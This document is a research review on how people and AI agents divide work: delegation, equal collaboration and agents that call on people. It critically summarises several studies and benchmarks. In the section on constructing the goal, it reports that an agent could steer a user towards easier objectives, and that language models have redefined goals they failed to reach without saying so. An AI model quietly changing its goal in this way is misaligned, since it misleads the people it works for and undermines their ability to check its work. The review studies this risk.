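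But the planning agent often failed to produce an output. With GPT-4o, the share of travel sessions that ended with a plan fell from 87% to 74%. The average score for delivered plans rose from 0.591 to 0.667. If missing outputs count as zero, the average is the delivery rate multiplied by the score of the delivered outputs, and it fell from 0.516 to 0.490. By this second measure, the planning agent does better in only 5 of the 12 combinations, and in none of the four for data analysis, though several differences are tiny. The apparent advantage of collaboration in simulation therefore depends heavily on whether one counts sessions without an output.

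Real people did not have this problem. Shao and colleagues recruited 99 participants who had relevant expertise or a real need for the result, and they completed 150 sessions with the GPT-4o planning agent. Participants made sure that every session produced an output. Each participant then compared the joint result with what an agent working alone had produced from the original request.

| Task | Preferred the joint result | 95% confidence interval | Satisfaction with the collaboration (out of 5) |
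|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 86% | 76–96% | 3.78 |
| Data analysis | 74% | 62–86% | 4.06 |
| Related work | 66% | 53–79% | 3.06 |

This is the best direct evidence for collaboration from either research team, because real people compared results on work they cared about. But the participants had helped shape the work they were judging, and people may prefer a plan they helped make to one they are seeing for the first time. Outside judges who didn't know how each result was produced would have provided a stricter test, though they couldn't have judged as well whether a trip suited the traveller.

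Satisfaction was lowest for the related-work task, where participants had strong views about how to organise the papers and often had to direct the agent step by step. Depending on the task, between 21% and 32% of participants' actions were direct changes to the workspace or their own searches rather than messages, so people evidently wanted to do some of the work themselves.

The agents often collaborated poorly. Shao and colleagues read all 150 sessions and found communication failures in 65% of them, such as the agent starting or finishing a task without telling the user. In 40%, the agent lost track of the situation, for example by repeating a question the user had already answered. Users still usually preferred the joint result, which suggests that they might have preferred it even more often with a better partner.

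Shao and colleagues also tested the effect of strict turns by hiring 20 professional travel planners and 20 data analysts to use the same agent with and without them. In each group, 70% preferred the version without strict turns. Satisfaction rose from 3.55 to 3.95 for travel planning and from 3.55 to 4.25 for data analysis. However, everyone used the turn-taking version first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

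### The travel-planning experiment

In the October 2025 version of the paper, Shen and colleagues used only the travel task and a simulated user for their own experiment. A typical request was for a five-day trip from Omaha to Michigan. A language model checked each plan against common sense and the user's constraints. The researchers measured utility as the average of the two pass rates and effort as the number of rounds. They describe both measures as deliberate simplifications.

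They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Each model ran as a solo agent and as each of two collaborative agents from Collaborative Gym. The one-stage agent chooses its next action directly, while the two-stage agent works like the planning agent above. A session ended when either side considered the task finished, or after 30 rounds.

Scores rose at first and levelled off after about five rounds for every model and agent. The table gives the average scores. The drop is written as a positive number, so a larger number means impatient users lose more.

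| Model | Agent | Solo score | First draft | Final plan | Best round | Usability drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | One-stage | 0.617 | 0.643 | 0.672 | 0.680 | 0.138 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Two-stage | 0.617 | 0.647 | 0.665 | 0.681 | 0.232 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | One-stage | 0.572 | 0.396 | 0.441 | 0.450 | 0.131 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Two-stage | 0.572 | 0.647 | 0.637 | 0.687 | 0.215 |
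| GPT-4o | One-stage | 0.518 | 0.483 | 0.479 | 0.507 | 0.099 |
| GPT-4o | Two-stage | 0.518 | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.544 | 0.194 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | One-stage | 0.482 | 0.498 | 0.496 | 0.534 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Two-stage | 0.482 | 0.514 | 0.498 | 0.539 | 0.154 |

An agent's design can greatly affect its performance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far worse with the one-stage design than it did alone, and clearly better with the two-stage design. The newer Claude Sonnet 4 performed about the same with either. Shen and colleagues suggest that weaker models need more structure to collaborate well. This is plausible, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence for it.

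A drawback of the two-stage design was a larger usability drop for every model. With Claude Sonnet 4, a user who quit early would have left with an average score of about 0.43, well below the first-draft average of 0.647. Most likely, some simulated users lost patience before there was a draft, when the score was still zero. An agent that asks good questions first may produce a better draft, but an impatient user may leave before seeing it.

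More effort from the user didn't necessarily mean better results. The simulated user wrote an average of 5,128 tokens per session with the one-stage GPT-4o agent, but only 541 with Claude Sonnet 4, whose plans were much better. In the logs, the weaker agents got stuck repeating actions. Within each model, scores tended to be highest when the agent and user shared the writing, and lower when either did nearly all of it. The balance may not have caused the scores, since a difficult trip could easily produce both a long exchange and a poor plan.

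### How far the scores support the argument

In their discussion, Shen and colleagues write that collaboration "consistently outperforms fully autonomous baselines", but their table contradicts this. The one-stage GPT-4o agent scores 0.507 in its best round, below the solo agent's 0.518, and the gap is wider for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.450 against 0.572. Elsewhere they are more careful, and say that extra effort from the user often brings little or no improvement.

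Using the best round also favors collaboration, since the solo agent gets only one attempt. Suppose an agent's drafts score 0.60 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and differ only by luck. The best of five such drafts would average about 0.66. This gain of 0.06, without any collaboration, is about as large as Claude Sonnet 4's advantage over working alone. Luck would add less in practice, but still something, because successive drafts of one plan resemble each other. A fairer test would also let the solo agent make several attempts and keep the best one.

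Comparing the final plan's score with the solo score avoids the problem. On that basis, collaboration scores higher in five of the eight rows and lower in three, including both GPT-4o rows.

In five of the table's eight rows, the final plan scored slightly lower than the first draft, and on average the refinement stage did not improve the plans. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two-stage agent led the solo agent by 0.075 at its first draft, then lost a little of that lead. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and the one-stage Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved their plans after the first draft. The table is therefore better evidence for settling some questions before drafting than for revising the draft together, even though revision is central to the five cases.

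Part of the explanation may be that the simulated user had little to add. In the one example that Shen and colleagues print, the user has private notes that two people want to visit two cities in New York, like Mexican and Indian food and have $6,300 to spend, all of which was already in the request. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that future simulations should give users knowledge that the model can't get any other way. A person with unspoken preferences might gain more from collaboration but might also be harder to satisfy, and simulated users differ from people in other ways too.

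More fundamentally, the user's goal in the experiment was a fixed set of constraints, and a program checked every draft against them. The experiment therefore doesn't test the central claim, that people discover what they want along the way. It also doesn't measure whether the user understood the plan, which matters in at least two of the five cases.

This experiment and Collaborative Gym's simulations aren't independent evidence either. Both teams tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. Shao and colleagues' delivery rate multiplied by their average score matches Shen and colleagues' solo or final score to within 0.005 for all three models and all three kinds of agent. The two teams must have used either the same sessions or very close repeats of them.

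The experiment covers only one kind of task, and all four models are long out of date. Newer models might get stuck less often and make better use of what a user tells them, which would favour collaboration. But they might also produce such good plans alone that the user can add little. We can't tell from these results which effect is larger.

### What interaction costs real users

In *From Task Success to Productive Success*, Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026) looked at effort in sessions with real people. They reanalysed sessions from Collaborative Gym and added 42 new ones, in which participants used GPT-5.1 to test a hypothesis about a dataset and chart the result. To estimate the user's effort in each session, they counted the tokens the user wrote at full weight and the tokens the agent wrote at half weight, because reading is faster than writing. A language model scored the quality of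 the results, and its scores agreed reasonably well with those of human raters.

Equally good results could take very different amounts of effort. Among the top-rated travel plans, token use ranged from 854 to 60,324, a difference of about 70 times. Evaluating only the finished plans would give the sessions at these two extremes the same rating, though few users would consider them equally good.

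The relationship between the amount of interaction and the quality of the result depended on the task. For related-work sections, the two were fairly strongly correlated (0.55, where 1 is a perfect correlation). For charts, the better sessions tended to be shorter. The related-work result fits the idea of effort scaling, since people with expertise had a lot to contribute. But it might also reflect motivation, because people who care more probably both work longer and produce something better.

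Imai and colleagues found that in the more productive sessions, agents asked questions earlier and users spent less effort correcting misunderstandings. So the total amount of interaction is a poor target. Ten messages that add the user's knowledge take about as much effort as ten that repeat an ignored instruction, but only the first ten improve the result. Shen and colleagues' round count has the same limitation, which they recognise when they suggest richer measures of effort.

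Adding collaborators can make the result worse. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) reports on 1,482 simulated sessions in Collaborative Gym, covering 38 archaeology data-analysis tasks, with the agent and its collaborators all running on DeepSeek V3.2. The agent scored 0.71 alone, 0.69 with a simulated data specialist, 0.68 with a simulated researcher, and 0.63 with both. The larger team did more work and exchanged more messages, but often left useful findings out of the final answer.

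In a second version, the team first agreed on who knew what and which actions needed whose approval. That raised the three-member team's score by 0.13, to about 0.76. This isn't clearly better than the agent alone, whose score had a standard error of 0.05.

The collaborators used the same model as the agent and differed only in their instructions, so they probably had little real expertise to offer. A human archaeologist would have much more. Even so, Kotalwar and colleagues show that supporters of collaboration can't assume an extra participant will help. The participant has to know something useful, and the team has to use it in the result.

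### Constructing the goal along with the solution

None of these experiments lets the goal itself change. That change is central to *Problem Solving Through Human–AI Preference-based Cooperation* (Dutta, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025, *Computational Linguistics*), which argues that on complex expert problems, a person and an agent should together construct both the solution and the objective it has to meet. The paper takes as its model colleagues who start with a rough draft, then revise both the draft and their idea of what would make it good.

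A complex knowledge task can be described as a search through possible solutions, including unfinished ones, at several levels of detail. The levels $X_0, X_1, \ldots, X_J$ run from the most abstract to the most concrete. For software, the top level might be a written specification, the next a diagram of the design, and the last the program itself. A function $f_j: X_j \to X_{j-1}$ turns a detailed solution into its more abstract version. Going the other way involves choices, because many programs fit the same diagram. These levels let an expert comment where their knowledge is most useful, for example on the specification rather than on individual lines of code.

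Each candidate $x$ has a utility $u_t(x)$, which reflects both what the expert wants and the agent's input on what to prefer. This utility changes over time $t$ as the expert and agent learn more about the problem. Nobody can write it down directly, so the agent estimates it as $\hat{u}_t$ from the expert's choices, instructions and edits, and looks for solutions that score well on that estimate. If the expert changes $x$ into $x'$, the agent should learn that $x'$ is better and apply the lesson elsewhere.

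In their worked example, a user asks for a Python program that simulates a double pendulum, a pendulum that hangs from the end of another. The process goes like this:

1. The agent offers two specifications, one with seven modules and one with five. The user picks the first, deletes the modules for utilities and for configuration, and adds one for handling errors.
2. The agent turns these actions into written rules, such as a preference for detailed, modular designs, and offers two new specifications. The user picks one.
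3. The agent generates four design diagrams from that specification. A language model compares them in pairs, using the rules, until two are left.
4. The agent writes a program from each of the two diagrams, and the user chooses between them.

The user hadn't mentioned error handling at the start, but it became part of the goal once there was a specification to react to. The example shows how such a system could work but doesn't test one, and Dutta and colleagues report no user study. A supporter of delegation might also point out that a good agent could have asked about error handling, or included it without asking.

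If users' objectives change during a collaboration, Shen and colleagues' formulas have a problem, because comparing utility across rounds only makes sense if the standard stays fixed. Suppose a traveller decides in round four that the trip should be restful. An itinerary full of museums that scored 0.70 in round two might now deserve 0.40, so "best round" no longer has a clear meaning. One could score every draft by the user's final goals instead, but the agent may have influenced those goals, so a high score might partly reflect its success in changing the user's mind.

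Dutta and colleagues see this influence as the main danger of their approach. An agent that has a say in the objective could steer the expert towards goals that are easier to meet, and they point out that language models have already redefined goals they failed to reach. They propose that the expert's preferences should take priority in any conflict, and that a second agent should warn the expert when the objective changes without a clear announcement. They don't claim to have a general solution. Delegation has a similar risk, because an agent working alone can also settle for an easier goal without saying so, and nobody is checking until the end.

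They argue that it makes sense for agents to imitate people, partly because AI systems can't yet solve complex expert problems on their own. Their examples are failures of GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, and this reason for cooperation gets weaker with each generation of models. The claim that the objective takes shape during the work is a stronger reason because it doesn't depend on models being weak.

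Dutta and colleagues also limit where the approach applies. It isn't necessary for simple problems, or for complex ones with a full specification that a computer can check, such as winning at chess. Someone clearing an inbox after a holiday may want to stay in charge and hand the agent small jobs, such as asking people to resend their requests. They also distinguish their equal partnership from work in which the agent runs the process and the person only supplies input when asked.

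## The case for agents that lead and call on people

Supporters of agent-led work, which Dutta and colleagues distinguish from equal partnership, want the agent to turn to a person only for what the person does better, such as stating a preference, supplying a private fact or approving a purchase. Agents already stop sometimes to ask questions, but in this approach the requests are part of the plan.

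*Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who work with AI spend too much effort managing it. Breaking up the task, writing prompts, checking outputs and fitting the pieces together all strain their attention and memory. The paper cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which combining people and AI tended to help where people outperformed AI and often hurt where AI outperformed people. Tang and colleagues suspect that the losses come from leaving people in charge of coordination, but this is their own interpretation.

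Poor delegation does more harm in longer runs. According to *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), these runs give users fewer chances to intervene, so the first instructions and the final check matter more.

### Who delegates better

In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) compared people delegating to an image-recognition program with the program delegating to people. They had 449 people classify the same 100 photographs, with ten possible labels for each. The program got 77.0% right alone, and people working alone averaged 71.7%. People who could hand any photograph to the program reached 74.0%, which is worse than the program alone. When the program handed photographs to people, accuracy rose to 87.0%.

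The program gave each of its answers a score, roughly its chance of being right, and would pass the photograph to a person if the score was below the human average of 71.7%. Perfect delegation would have reached about 90%. But Fügener and colleagues calculated the results of delegation afterwards, from people who had classified all 100 photographs, so the program didn't actually assign photographs to anyone during the experiment.

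Fügener and colleagues attribute people's poor delegation to weak knowledge of their own ability. In the first experiment, among photographs that fewer than 70% of people got right, people were no more likely to hand over the hardest ones. Distrust of the program doesn't seem to explain the poor delegation. In a second experiment, the researchers told one group to hand over every photograph they weren't certain about, and did this automatically for another group. Accuracy rose by only 1.9 and 2.7 percentage points, respectively, and neither group clearly beat the program.

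People did have some sense of their limits, however. Among the photographs they kept, they were right on 87% of those they felt surest about and 43% of those they felt least sure about. Von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) found that explaining an AI's general logic to people helped them judge their own ability more accurately, and they then delegated more often and more effectively. Poor delegation by people is therefore a weaker argument for agent-led work than the photograph results alone suggest.

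### Training a policy for when a person should step in

Feng and colleagues, who borrowed the self-driving scale, built an early system of this kind for language-model agents in 2024. Before each step, a small model called the collaboration policy reads the history of the task and assigns the step to the agent or to a person. Feng and colleagues trained it to maximise

$$R = T - \lambda C$$

where $T$ is the score on the task, $C$ is the number of steps a person takes and $\lambda$ is the price of each one. With $\lambda = 0.08$, a human step has to add more than 8 points to a score out of 100 to be worthwhile.

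The training data came from 14 graduate students hired to work through 141 HotpotQA questions with an agent running on GPT-3.5. Each step went to a student or the agent at random, which produced about 1,900 records of how different divisions of work turned out. In a test with real people, the policy trained on these records achieved a higher $R$ than prompting the agent to decide when it needed help.

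GPT-4 took the human's role in most of the other tests because human labour was expensive. These included StrategyQA, whose questions require unstated reasoning steps, and InterCode, where the task is to write database queries. The table gives the task scores before the penalty for human steps.

| Task | Agent alone | Simulated person alone | Trained policy | Steps given to the simulated person |
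|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 22.4 | 54.8 | 46.9 | 51% |
| StrategyQA | 60.0 | 68.0 | 66.0 | 20% |
| InterCode | 53.0 | 73.0 | 62.0 | 4% |

On InterCode, the policy achieved almost half of the possible improvement while handing only 4% of the steps to a person, so a few well-timed interventions can help a lot. But the person, real or simulated, was much better at the tasks than the agent. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes this and that agents may overtake people.

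The formula also penalizes every human step equally, whether it takes ten seconds or an hour. It gives no credit for steps the person wanted to take or had a right to decide.

### How Human Tool works

Human Tool relies on prompts rather than a trained policy. Its design follows the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to describe software tools to a language model so that it can call them. Tang and colleagues describe the person to the agent in much the same way, as something with known abilities and limits that it can call when needed. The system works as follows:

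1. The person answers eight multiple-choice questions about their abilities, what they know and how much they want to decide. The answers become a profile in the agent's prompt. One sample traveller, Alice, can plan simple trips, is often unsure what she likes, and leaves most decisions to AI but makes the major ones herself.
2. The agent states the overall goal and divides it into major tasks, subtasks and steps.
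3. It labels each step as work for the AI or for the person, using the eight triggers in the table below.
4. When it reaches a step for the person, it marks the step as waiting and asks for what it needs. It may offer hints, ask follow-up questions or challenge the person's idea.
5. It adds the answer to the plan and carries on. At the end, it asks the person to approve the result.

| Part of the profile | What it covers | What triggers a call |
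|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Judgment, creativity, professional skill, dealing with the outside world | A decision, a new idea or an action the agent can't take |
| Information | Expertise, private facts, preferences | Missing professional knowledge, private information or a personal preference |
| Authority | Decisions the person keeps, data the person will share | A need for someone to take responsibility or give permission |

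Human Tool's profile relies on people's own reports of their abilities. This is a weakness, because the case for letting agents delegate rests partly on people misjudging those abilities. Their answers about preferences and permissions are probably more reliable, since nobody else is better placed to give them.

### The experiment with 32 participants

Tang and colleagues tested Human Tool on 32 people aged 21 to 35, most of them frequent users of AI. Half planned trips and half wrote story outlines. Each person did two comparable 15-minute tasks, one with Human Tool and one with an ordinary chat assistant that had the same model (GPT-4o) and software tools but let the person lead the work. Tang and colleagues varied the order to cancel out the effect of practice.

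A program checked the travel plans against constraints, such as a $1,200 budget for two people who would rather not drive. A language model scored the stories, and 20 independent raters compared them in pairs. Participants also rated their mental effort and how usable each system was.

In the table below, the effect size is the average difference between the two conditions divided by the standard deviation of those differences. It is calculated from the published test statistics, assuming that all 16 people in each group supplied data. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect.

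| Measure | Chat assistant | Human Tool | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel: accuracy (%) | 72.7 | 86.7 | 0.90 |
| Travel: usability | 58.2 | 70.9 | 0.70 |
| Stories: score from a language model | 58.6 | 68.4 | 0.81 |
| Stories: share of comparisons won | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Stories: mental effort (lower is better) | 87.9 | 70.6 | 0.68 |
| Stories: usability | 60.2 | 79.8 | 1.30 |

Mental effort also fell for travel planning, but not by a statistically significant amount. With 16 people per task, the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 14-point gain in travel accuracy runs from about 6 to 22 points. Tang and colleagues also chose to report mainly significant results, so the findings from their many questionnaires may look more favourable than they were.

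Participants got better work for no more effort, but it is less clear that this came from putting the agent in charge. Human Tool also had a profile of the user, instructions for breaking down tasks, and a friendlier style with encouragement and emoji. Participants credited the clear, step-by-step structure, which a person-led system could also offer.

Tang and colleagues also didn't test the agent working alone, so the experiment can't show whether calling on a person beats delegation. They didn't compare Human Tool with an agent built for equal partnership, such as those in Collaborative Gym.

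### Whether agents know when to call

In Human Tool's logs, the agent mostly called on people for choices and preferences rather than trivial confirmations. Recognising when a person would do better is harder for an agent. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5-mini broke the questions it was least certain about into parts, nearly nine per question on average. The model answered each part and rated its confidence. People recruited online answered the parts where its confidence was below 0.8, about a fifth of the total, and the model combined the answers to the parts into a final answer.

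Across the whole test, this raised accuracy from 68.9% to at most 69.2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. One reason is that the model's confidence poorly predicted which questions people would get right. The image program in Fügener and colleagues' experiment had a far more useful confidence score.

Breaking up the question could also leave out what it was meant to answer. When the task was to judge whether an AI in a conversation was being deceptive, GPT-5-mini instead split up the conversation's topic, such as gardening advice. None of the parts were about deception, so people could not help with it. Xu and colleagues used a small model and laypeople, and experts might have contributed more.

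Without judging its own ability, an agent can detect that it hasn't been told a traveller's budget or given permission to spend money. The evidence therefore better supports having agents call on people for private information and authority than for superior skill.

The person also has to cooperate. In an interview with Scientific American, a journalist who let AI agents run a start-up said the agents had trouble supervising a human intern and getting her to do the work they wanted. This is only one example, but participants in a paid study lasting about an hour and a half have unusually strong reasons to answer when asked.

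### The objection from human agency

Even if agent-led work produces better results, people may not want to work that way. Some of Tang and colleagues' participants felt "carried along" by the agent. Feeling that an idea is one's own also matters for carrying it out. According to *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), working with language models often weakens this feeling, and it may help restore it if people contribute more.

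Tang and colleagues answer that the term "tool" describes how the software coordinates the work and takes no authority away from the person. They think people have more influence when the agent consults them only on decisions that matter. But the agent chooses those decisions, so someone who only answers its questions may not notice if it never asks the most important one.

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, studied how large a role people want. They devised the Human Agency Scale, which rates tasks by how much human involvement they need:

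| Level | Role of the person |
|---|---|
| H1 | None, because the agent does the whole task |
| H2 | A little input helps the agent do its best work |
| H3 | An equal partner, and the pair does better than either alone |
| H4 | The agent needs the person's input to succeed |
| H5 | The agent can't function unless the person is involved throughout |

Agent-led work fits H2 most naturally, but an agent could also lead at H4 by calling on people often. The scale measures how much people take part, not who takes the initiative.

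Between January and May 2025, 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations rated 844 tasks from their own jobs. Each worker began with a spoken interview about their work and rated only tasks they had done before. They considered how much they enjoyed a task and whether they feared for their job, then rated how much they wanted AI to do the task for them. They also chose a level on the scale for each task. Separately, 52 AI experts rated what agents could do and how much human involvement each task needed.

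Workers most often chose H3 in 47 of the 104 occupations. Editing was the only occupation in which they mainly chose H5. Experts most often chose H1 in 16 occupations, including computer programmers and travel agents. Workers and experts chose the same level for only 26.9% of tasks. Workers chose a higher level of human involvement than experts thought necessary for 47.5% of tasks, and a lower one for the remaining quarter.

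This gap is weaker evidence of what workers want than it appears. The survey asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", not how much workers wanted. A worker who thinks agents are unreliable would choose a high level even if they would gladly hand over the task. The experts also didn't agree closely, scoring 0.51 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

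The question about automation is a better guide, because it asked workers to suppose that AI could do the whole task. Their average answer favored automation, scoring above the midpoint, for 46.1% of tasks, mostly because they wanted time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, the figure was only 17.1%. Overall, 31.6% of tasks fell into what Shao and colleagues call the "red light" zone, where experts thought agents could do the work but workers had little desire to hand it over.

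### Whether preferences will change

Supporters of agent-led work can reply that most of these workers were judging something they had barely tried. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may not have fully understood what agents could do, and that the results describe early 2025. Among workers who voiced concerns in the interviews, 45.0% doubted that AI was accurate or capable enough, a worry that better agents could remove.

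Other reasons are less likely to fade. Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed. Of those with concerns, 23.0% feared losing their jobs, and more capable agents could make that fear worse. Workers who used language models every day at work didn't want significantly more automation, after controlling for other differences, including attitudes to AI. A later study, CollabSkill, found that people's preferred level of agent autonomy did not change after practice.

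Averages also hide a lot of disagreement. After allowing for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, differences between tasks accounted for only about 5% of the remaining variation in how much they wanted automation. Much of the rest may be noise, but people who do the same task evidently want different things from an agent, so a single setting for each occupation would suit many of them badly. Human Tool's questions about authority are a crude way to let each person choose, but people answer them before the work starts and may want something different once it is under way.

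## Whether the task can be stated in advance

Delegation relies more heavily on the task description than collaboration or agent-led work does, because the agent has to guess at anything important the description leaves out. The other two approaches give the person later chances to supply the missing information. How much this helps depends on why the information was missing.

When a request doesn't include everything a person wants, they may have left something out by oversight. They may instead know what they want but be unable to put it into words, or they may not know yet because they will form a view only after seeing some of the work.

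### Why descriptions fall short

Omissions are the easiest to repair. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that spends 30 steps building a quarterly report around calendar quarters when the user meant fiscal quarters. The user knew this from the start, and one short question would have prevented the wasted work.

Tacit knowledge is harder to draw out. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick a friend's face out of a crowd but can't explain how they do it. Polanyi also described a partial solution. Police had begun to show witnesses a large collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features, so that someone who couldn't describe a face could choose the parts that matched. Similarly, a magazine editor who can tell that a paragraph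 is wrong for the magazine may struggle to define the house style but can easily choose between two versions of the paragraph.

Sometimes people can't state a task in advance because they don't yet know everything they want. Herbert Simon, in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), argued that a well-structured problem needs, among other things, a definite test for whether a proposed solution is right. An architect starting on a house has no such test, because the client has a budget and some wishes, and further requirements come to mind only as the design takes shape. But Simon thought that well-structured and ill-structured problems differ by degree, and that designers cope by working on one well-structured piece at a time. This strengthens the case for delegation, since an agent could do many of the pieces alone even if nobody could specify the whole house.

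Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber made a stronger claim in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They argued that "wicked" problems, such as urban poverty, have no definitive formulation, because the facts a planner needs depend on the solution the planner has in mind. Someone who blames poverty on poor schools will gather different evidence from someone who blames the job market. Each attempt at a solution also has lasting effects, so a city can't build a motorway just to see how it works. Rittel and Webber were writing about public policy. These difficulties are milder in most knowledge work, where a user who dislikes a chart, for example, can ask for another.

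Donald Schön studied how professionals handle such problems. In *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), he describes an architecture teacher, Quist, reworking a student's design for a school on an awkward slope. Quist draws a layout, looks at how it affects the rest of the building, and adjusts his aims in response. Someone who saw only the finished drawing would miss every point where those aims could have changed.

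This supports the view of Shen and colleagues that goals evolve with the work, although Schön studied only a handful of cases and measured nothing. Quist was also responding to his own sketch, so an agent could do the same by itself. But the aims belong to the user, and an agent that revises them alone may end up with a good solution to a problem the user doesn't have.

### When a question is worth its cost

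An invented example shows why the source of the gap matters. Suppose an agent's default reading of a request is right with probability 0.7. An output is worth 10 if it is based on the right reading and 2 if it is based on a wrong one. The agent can go ahead, ask a question, or show the person a rough draft. Asking subtracts 1 for the person's time and the interruption, and a draft subtracts 1.5 for the work of producing and looking at it.

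| What the agent does | Chance of the right reading | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead without asking | 70% | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 |
| Asks a person who knows the answer | 100% | 10 − 1 = 9.0 |
| Asks a person who is right 75% of the time | 75% | 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 − 1 = 7.0 |
| Shows that person a rough draft | 95% | 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 2 − 1.5 = 8.1 |

Asking is the best choice if the person forgot to mention something. If they are unsure what they want, asking is worse than guessing, because the question interrupts them and helps them little. A draft helps them because reacting to something concrete is easier than answering in the abstract.

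More generally, let $p$ be the chance that the agent's own reading is right, $q$ the chance that the reading is right after a question, $R$ and $W$ the values of a right and a wrong output, and $c$ the cost of asking. A question is worthwhile when

$$(q - p)(R - W) > c$$

With the numbers above, a question is worth asking only if $q$ exceeds 82.5%, and a draft is better than a question unless $q$ is at least 89%. If the agent's own guess were right more than 87.5% of the time, even a perfect answer wouldn't justify the interruption. The agent should therefore ask about details the person left out, but show a draft when the person can't yet say what they want. The draft has to be easy to read, because hundreds of lines of analysis code would take the reader far more than the 1.5 assumed here.

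The value of an answer also falls as work proceeds. According to Gulati and colleagues, if a share $C$ of the work so far depends on the missing information and can't be undone, an answer is worth at most $1 - C$ times its initial value. In the example, a correct answer at the start adds 2.4 before the deduction for asking, so asking stops being worthwhile once $C$ passes about 58%.

To measure this, Gulati and colleagues removed information from agents' tasks and supplied it at set points during the run. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. On tool-use tasks with an unclear goal, agents solved 78% when they learned the goal a tenth of the way through, 50% at three tenths and 39% at seven tenths. Agents that never learned it solved 40%. Early delivery mattered less when the missing information was a data source. Learning of it a tenth of the way through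 raised the success rate from 33% to 46%, and learning of it halfway through raised it to 36%. Some of these comparisons rest on very few tasks, so the steep early fall is more trustworthy than the small later differences.

Models that were free to ask questions tended to ask them too late. In 100 sessions of simulated office work per model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

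### Tests with information missing

Several benchmarks measure how much worse agents perform when the task description is incomplete, and how much of that loss they recover by asking questions. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified into vague summaries. Agents worked from the full issue, the summary alone, or the summary plus a simulated user who had the full issue and answered questions.

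When the instructions required agents to ask questions, they solved up to 74% more issues than with the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the score it got when given the full issues. It read the code first, then asked roughly four questions per issue, mostly about how the program should behave. Alibaba's Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six, including some it could have answered by reading the code.

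When asking was optional, most models rarely asked questions. Claude Sonnet 4 asked none on about 44% of the vague issues under a neutral instruction, and none on about 18% when told that questions were critical to success. Qwen 3 Coder, which solves fully described issues about as well, never asked under any instruction. The results distinguish a model's ability to use answers from its tendency to ask for them, although these models are now old and the summaries left out more code and error messages than real vague issues do.

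*LHAW* (Pu, Lee et al., 2026) removed one or two pieces of information from longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 could solve all 100 of the tool-use tasks when it had the full description. It solved 47% with information missing, and 78% when it could also ask a simulated user questions.

The size of the drop partly reflects how the researchers built the test, since they wanted half of these incomplete tasks to be ones that agents had failed in every trial. The recovery is more informative because it shows that asking questions can restore much of the lost performance. But Opus 4.5 still failed 22 tasks that it could do with a full description, even though the user was always available and had the missing text.

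Pu and colleagues also varied what they told the agent about the user's availability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when told the user was sitting beside it, waiting to help, and 124 when told the user was a busy executive. The gain in partial progress on the tasks fell from 25.6 to 16.7 points. The agent kept about two-thirds of the gain with fewer than half as many questions, which suggests that an agent can ask fairly selectively without losing most of what a person could add.

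*UserBench* (Qian, Liu et al., 2025) comes closer to tacit knowledge. Its simulated travellers start with a vague request and reveal their preferences only through hints, when asked or when the conversation stalls. A traveller who wants direct flights might mention having a packed schedule. On average, the tested models' answers met all of the traveller's preferences only 20% of the time. In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4's questions uncovered 26% of the preferences, the highest share of any model.

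This shows that agents in mid-2025 were poor at drawing out people's preferences. It doesn't show how they would do with someone who can't express a preference, because the simulated traveller has an exact list of preferences and only states them indirectly.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People also spread a request over several messages, adding details as they think of them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested standalone models on this by splitting 600 ordinary benchmark tasks across several messages. In one task, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The original version gives all of this in one message, and the model has to work out that Jay gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball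 fight, and each later message adds one fact.

Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance fell by an average of 39%. Models that received the same pieces as a list in a single message kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Most of the loss came from unreliability, as scores in the best tenth of runs fell by only 16% but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The models tended to propose full answers too early, fill in missing details with assumptions, and then build on their own mistakes.

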